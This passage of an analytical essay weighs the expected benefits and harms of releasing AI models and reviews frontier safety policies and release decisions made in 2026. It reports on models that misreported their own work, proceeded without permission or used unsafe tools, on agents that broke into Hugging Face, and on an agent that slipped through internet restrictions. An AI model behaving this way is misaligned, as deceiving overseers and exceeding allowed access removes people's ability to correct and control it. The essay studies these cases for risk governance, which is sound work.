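| Harm compared with benefit | Risk-neutral | r(p) = p² | r(p) = p^2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 29% | 23% |
| 10 times | 9.1% | 4.7% | 3.6% |
| 100 times | 0.99% | 0.50% | 0.38% |
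| 2,000 times | 0.050% | 0.025% | 0.019% |

When the harm is much larger than the benefit, a developer's limit is roughly the risk-neutral limit divided by the exponent in r, so the very cautious developer's limit is only 2.6 times stricter. Misjudging the size of the harm by a factor of ten changes the limit by about the same factor. When the possible harm is catastrophic, disagreements about a release are therefore more likely to come from different estimates than from different attitudes to risk.

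Diminishing returns also lower the limit. Suppose a release would either raise everyone's consumption by 1% or cut it in half. In money, the loss is 50 times the gain, so a risk-neutral developer would accept up to about a 2% chance of the loss. That limit falls to 1.4% with logarithmic utility, 0.98% at γ = 2 and 0.65% at γ = 3.

H is the average harm, so a developer can't use the most common harm in its place. Suppose a model has a 94.9% chance of doing 1 unit of good, a 5% chance of doing 1 unit of harm and a 0.1% chance of doing 2,000 units of harm. If the model does harm, it will almost certainly be 1 unit, and the limit for harm of that size is 50%. But the average harm is about 40 units, which lowers the limit to 2.4%, less than half the model's 5.1% chance of harm.

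A company may also be tempted to count only its own profits and losses. If it would receive a tenth of the benefit and bear a thousandth of the harm, then a total harm 2,000 times the total benefit would be only 20 times the benefit for the company. Counting only its own share, the company could accept a chance of harm of up to 4.8%, almost a hundred times the limit for everyone together.

The fourth premise matters because developers can change q. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), who heads the AI company Anthropic, argues that the risk depends heavily on how developers train and test their systems, and on whether they hold back a system when something looks wrong. He rejects the comparison to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. A release can therefore pass the B/(B + H) test and still be a worse choice than waiting. If H is 2,000 times B and the chance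 of harm is 0.04%, releasing now gains 0.2 × B on average. If a delay would give up 5% of the benefit but halve the chance of harm, waiting would gain 0.55 × B on average.

### What AI researchers expect

Many AI researchers have believed both that AI will probably be good and that it might be catastrophic. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 and found that 68.3% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. Between 38% and 51% of all respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome that bad.

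These answers are three years old and predate the AI agents that developers were deciding about in 2026, so they are not a current forecast. They still show why a majority's view that the outcome will probably be good isn't enough to decide whether to proceed. A risk-neutral optimist who sees a 5% chance of extinction should go ahead only if extinction would be less than 19 times as bad as success would be good. Many people would put the ratio higher, especially if they count future generations.

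The same reasoning can lead a pessimist to favour going ahead. Someone who thinks modest harm is likely but sees a small chance of an enormous benefit faces a choice like gamble B. Among the researchers who thought bad outcomes more likely than good ones, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

The survey was about the long-run effects of AI as a whole. A developer releasing one model needs to know how much that model adds to existing benefits and risks, which the survey did not measure.

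### The release rules of late 2026

The leading developers have written rules for deciding whether to release a model. Most of these rules require developers to check for dangerous capabilities and have safeguards in place before releasing a model that has them, rather than to calculate the expected benefit of release. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, developers' policies share a commitment to halt development if worrying capabilities appear before the right protections are ready.

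OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks capabilities in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model reaches the "High" level in an area if it significantly increases the risk of such harm through existing routes, and the "Critical" level if it opens an unprecedented new route. OpenAI may release a model at the High level only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm". A model at the Critical level needs such safeguards even during development.

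This is a cap on the chance of severe harm, much like Roy's safety-first rule for investors. The framework doesn't put a number on "sufficiently", and the model's expected benefit is not formally part of the test. This omission makes the rule harder to get around by argument, but the cap cannot suit every release. If the harm would be $300 billion, the B/(B + H) rule allows about a 1% chance of it for a release that would otherwise bring $3 billion in benefits, but only a 0.1% chance for one that would bring $300 million. Like other safety-first rules, the cap also puts very different disasters in one category, since thousands of deaths and the death of everyone both count as severe.

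OpenAI's rules use more than one baseline. For biological weapons, the framework measures how much the model would help a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, so a model can reach the High level even if rival models already offer the same help. But another clause lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must then judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

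These conditions address a weakness in comparisons with rivals. Suppose every developer may add a tenth of a percentage point to the yearly risk from existing models. If twenty developers each do so, the yearly risk rises by two percentage points. OpenAI's clause slows this increase, but "more protective than the rival" could still be a low standard if the rival takes few precautions.

The rules also cover inconclusive tests. The framework treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may find better ways to draw out its abilities. In August 2026 OpenAI applied this kind of caution to Astra, a model it was about to finish, and announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. By September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company had concluded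 that Astra met the Critical threshold, because with the right tools the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level.

The framework was changing by then. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules in August and paused its largest planned training run of one kind, after an unreleased model reached external systems during a test. OpenAI also has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for models that European law covers. The two documents may define catastrophic risk differently, so one release can face two standards.

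Anthropic comes closer to weighing benefits against harms. The April version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which a July version has since replaced, described the policy as a way to make sure that "the benefits of our models exceed their costs" from the point of view of the whole world. Read literally, that is a test of expected benefit that gives no extra weight to the worst outcomes.

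The company applies the policy through regular risk reports. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that these reports give the company's reasons for continuing and assess both the overall risk and the marginal risk, which is the part that Anthropic's own models add. Reporting both helps because a small marginal risk can hide a large overall one, as in the example of the twenty releases. Anthropic also sets capability thresholds, including one for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause development even where the policy does not require it.

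Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses both expected harm and probability in its headings. One heading states that the *expected harm* from known misalignment (an AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend) is low. Another states that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour without anyone noticing is *very unlikely*. Expected harm already accounts for the size of the harm, but to weigh the second claim, a reader needs to know how unlikely the misalignment is and how much damage it could do. Chances of 1% and 0.01% are both "very unlikely", but if the harm would be 2,000 times the benefit, only the 0.01% chance would justify a release.

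The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is closer to OpenAI's. It defines critical capability levels at which a model without protective measures could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Before a model that has reached one of these levels is released to the public, the framework calls for a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves much of the judgment to developers, so two companies can sign it and accept different risks. Signatories must set criteria in advance for how much systemic risk is acceptable and proceed only if the model meets them. Setting the criteria before seeing the model makes it harder for a company to accept a risk because it has already spent money on the model. A model at least as safe as one that has already passed can skip some outside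 evaluation.

### Two decisions from the autumn of 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to Astra. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carried a Wall Street Journal report, the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to continue with a task without asking permission. It sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

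Most users would probably have been better off with the new model on most days, so going by the chance of benefit, OpenAI should have released it. The company instead compared the model with a minimum standard. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that there is a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and making it persist at hard tasks. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users.

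The decision also makes sense as a comparison of averages if the baseline is the previous model, which OpenAI's customers already had. The benefit of releasing GPT-6.1 Astra was then only its improvement over that model, and only until something better arrived. Suppose the old model is worth 100 to its users and the new one 105, and the new one adds a chance of a harm of 1,000. The benefit over the old model is 5, so release is better on average only if the added chance of harm is below 0.5%. With no model at all as the baseline, the benefit would be 105 and the limit 9.5%. Users did not have to wait long for a newer model, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* reported.

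The same comparison can favour a release. Releasing a model that carries some risk can still lower the total risk if it is safer than the model it replaces and users switch to it. However, the expected harm depends on how much damage each failure does as well as how often the model misbehaves. If a new model misbehaved a tenth as often as the old one but each failure did more than ten times as much damage, releasing it would increase the expected harm. This might happen if the new model were much more capable.

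Anthropic made the opposite decision and released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. It had argued in its August risk report that the expected harm from known misalignment was low, but that report predates Mythos 5.2 and is at most indirect evidence about it.

A further question was whether Mythos 5.2 had crossed the threshold for speeding up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two documents that Anthropic issued a day apart. In the first, a report on the model, Anthropic concluded that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In the second, an amendment to its stock-market filing, Anthropic announced that the company had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Both can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the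 company's research. Testing each model separately could therefore miss a danger that comes from the whole series.

A model can also cause harm without being released to the public. Many of the publicly known incidents of 2026 involved OpenAI models that the company never planned to release, including the agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out stricter rules that the company adopted afterwards. The rules define three stages (research, use by employees and release to outsiders) and require a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI accepts that these requirements slow its releases.

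### Weights that nobody can recall

The two main ways for a company to release a model are to host it on its own computers and let customers use it over the internet, or to publish its weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. A company that hosts a model can watch how people use it, add safeguards later and withdraw it if something goes wrong. Once people have downloaded the weights, they can run the model on their own machines and retrain it to remove its safeguards, and the company can't take it back.

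Suppose a model would bring a benefit of 1 a month for two years, but there is a 10% chance that it has a flaw that makes it do harm of 10 a month instead. If it has the flaw, everyone learns of it after a month.

| | No flaw (90%) | Flaw (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted; the company withdraws it after a month | +24 | −10 | +20.6 |
| Downloadable weights; the harm continues | +24 | −240 | −2.4 |

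The chance of benefit is 90% in both rows, but even a risk-neutral company should release the hosted version and keep the weights private. The example leaves out some benefits of downloadable weights, which researchers can study and which let users avoid depending on one company. If these benefits were large enough, the answer would change.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts publishing the weights of an existing model as a significant change that can make earlier safety reports out of date. Under the framework, if the company plans to publish a model's weights, testers should consider retraining the model before they judge it.

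A company can reverse a hosted release only if it notices the harm in time and still controls every copy of the model. If someone steals the weights, the company moves to the second row of the table. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, partly to protect their weights.

### Risks that add up

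Häggström warns about applying a 2% limit to each model separately. If each release carries a 2% risk of catastrophe and the risks are independent, the chance of getting through n releases without a catastrophe is 0.98^n, which falls below one half at the 35th release.

| Number of releases | Chance of catastrophe at 2% each | At 0.1% each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 1.0% |
| 35 | 51% | 3.4% |
| 100 | 87% | 9.5% |

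Someone who would accept a 2% risk from AI as a whole could therefore allow only about 0.06% for each of 35 releases. A fixed limit per release would also let a company take ten times the risk for the same total benefit by splitting one upgrade into ten smaller ones. The B/(B + H) rule prevents this because, when the harm is very large, the limit shrinks in proportion to the benefit, so a tenth of the upgrade justifies only about a tenth of the risk.

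The figures in the table are too high if the risks have a common cause. Suppose there is a 50% chance that every release carries a 4% risk and a 50% chance that none carries any. The first release still has a 2% risk, but the chance of catastrophe over 35 releases is 38% instead of 51%. After 35 safe releases, the chance that releases are dangerous would fall from 50% to 19%, and the risk of the next one would be about 0.8%.

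A good record is therefore evidence of safety, provided that new models resemble the old ones. Häggström doubts that they do. He accepts that testing has worked so far in the sense that no released model has caused a society-wide disaster, but he thinks this is mostly because the models were not yet capable enough to challenge the tests. Each new generation is more capable than the one that produced the good record, so the record is weakest as evidence about the most important releases.

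### The most optimistic developer decides

When several developers could each release a similar dangerous system, one developer's decision is enough for such a system to be released. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). The curse can arise even when everyone is careful and well-meaning, because each person estimates the value of the same action with some error and anyone whose estimate is positive can act alone.

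Suppose releasing a certain kind of system has a true expected benefit of −1, and each developer's estimate follows a bell curve around that value with a standard deviation of 1. A single developer has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that the release would do good. If developers' errors are independent, the chance that at least one reaches that conclusion is 58% with five developers and 82% with ten.

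Developers can correct for the curse by pooling their judgments. If the five averaged their estimates and acted on the result, they would release the system only 1.3% of the time, compared with about 3% under a majority vote. Without such an agreement, a developer can still correct for it by asking why others have held back. If four competent rivals could have released a similar system and chose not to, their restraint is evidence that the fifth developer's estimate is too high.

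The curse is weaker when developers make the same mistakes, for instance because they all use the same tests. Five developers with identical errors would be no more likely to release the system than one, but pooling their estimates would not make them more accurate. Giving each developer a veto is also a poor solution, because the most pessimistic one would then decide. If their errors were independent and the true expected benefit were +1 instead of −1, all five would agree to the release only 42% of the time.

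Competition adds to the problem, as in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model of racing firms. In September 2026, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX endorsed the idea, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Mathur reports that Anthropic then put off training its next model by at least six weeks, a substantial delay when leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A company that waits alone gives up part of its lead and may not prevent the release it fears. Amodei has therefore proposed mandatory outside testing and regulators who could block a release, or even training, if the risk is unacceptable. Such a regulator would take the decision away from the most optimistic developer, but the outcome would then depend heavily on how cautious the regulator was.

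### When nobody knows the probability

Applying the B/(B + H) rule requires a value for q, and there is no agreed way to find one for new AI systems. Suppose again that H is 2,000 times B, and that one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.01% while another puts it at 1%. The release gains 0.8 × B on average under the first estimate and loses 19 × B under the second. Somebody who finds the two experts equally credible should use the average of their estimates, about 0.5%, which is ten times the limit. They would have to be about 96% confident in the first expert before the release became acceptable. When the possible harm is very large, even a modest chance that the more pessimistic estimate is right can make a release unacceptable.

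Tests can only partly resolve the disagreement. If a model behaves well in all of n independent trials, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.05% would therefore take about 6,000 trials without a failure, and those trials would have to resemble real use. Häggström objects that no finite number of tests can cover all the situations a model will meet, and that people often discover new abilities in a model for months after its release. He also considers testing circular if a model can deceive its testers, because they can trust the results only if they already know the model is honest.

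Häggström compares the release of GPT-4 in 2023 with the first nuclear test in 1945. Some physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them investigated, found this very unlikely and recommended further work, and the test went ahead. In the report it published when it released GPT-4, OpenAI judged that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources, and recommended further research. Both decisions turned out well, and physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited. But the people who decided to go ahead in 1945 did not know this, so the good result doesn't show that they had enough evidence.

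Objections of this kind support Häggström's view that developers should have to show that the risk is small, at least where the harm could be enormous. Where the possible harm is smaller, requiring such proof may prevent more good than harm. The objections don't justify refusing every release whose risk is uncertain, because the risk of any release is uncertain to some degree.

### Small, reversible releases

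Most releases are small changes that the developer can reverse, unlike a nuclear test. A developer may, for example, make a hosted model slightly faster, correct its grammar in a few languages or offer a new feature to 1% of its customers. If the change turns out badly, the developer will still have learned something that no laboratory test would have revealed.

When a bad release does little harm and can be quickly reversed, expected benefit is a good guide, and requiring that a release will probably help can be too strict. Suppose an update has a 40% chance of being an improvement, in which case users gain 3. Otherwise, users lose 0.5 before the developer notices the problem and restores the old version a few days later. The expected gain is 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 0.5 = +0.9. A developer who released only updates that would probably help would reject this one, and would give up an expected total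 gain of 45 over fifty such updates. A net loss over all fifty would be extremely unlikely, so risk aversion hardly changes the answer.

This is a strong reply to anyone who would judge every release as if it could cause a catastrophe. It assumes that the harm would be small and that the developer would notice and undo it, which has to be judged separately for each release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* makes a similar distinction by reserving the strictest scrutiny for severe harms that are immediate or cannot be remedied.

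The evidence from 2026 on how quickly developers notice problems is mixed. When one of OpenAI's agents got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions in September, a new monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, according to Mint. But OpenAI was still investigating earlier incidents that it had discovered only in recent months, and according to Rai, it thought it might find more. The faults of GPT-6.1 Astra were a particular problem because a model that misreports what it has done makes its mistakes harder to learn from and correct.
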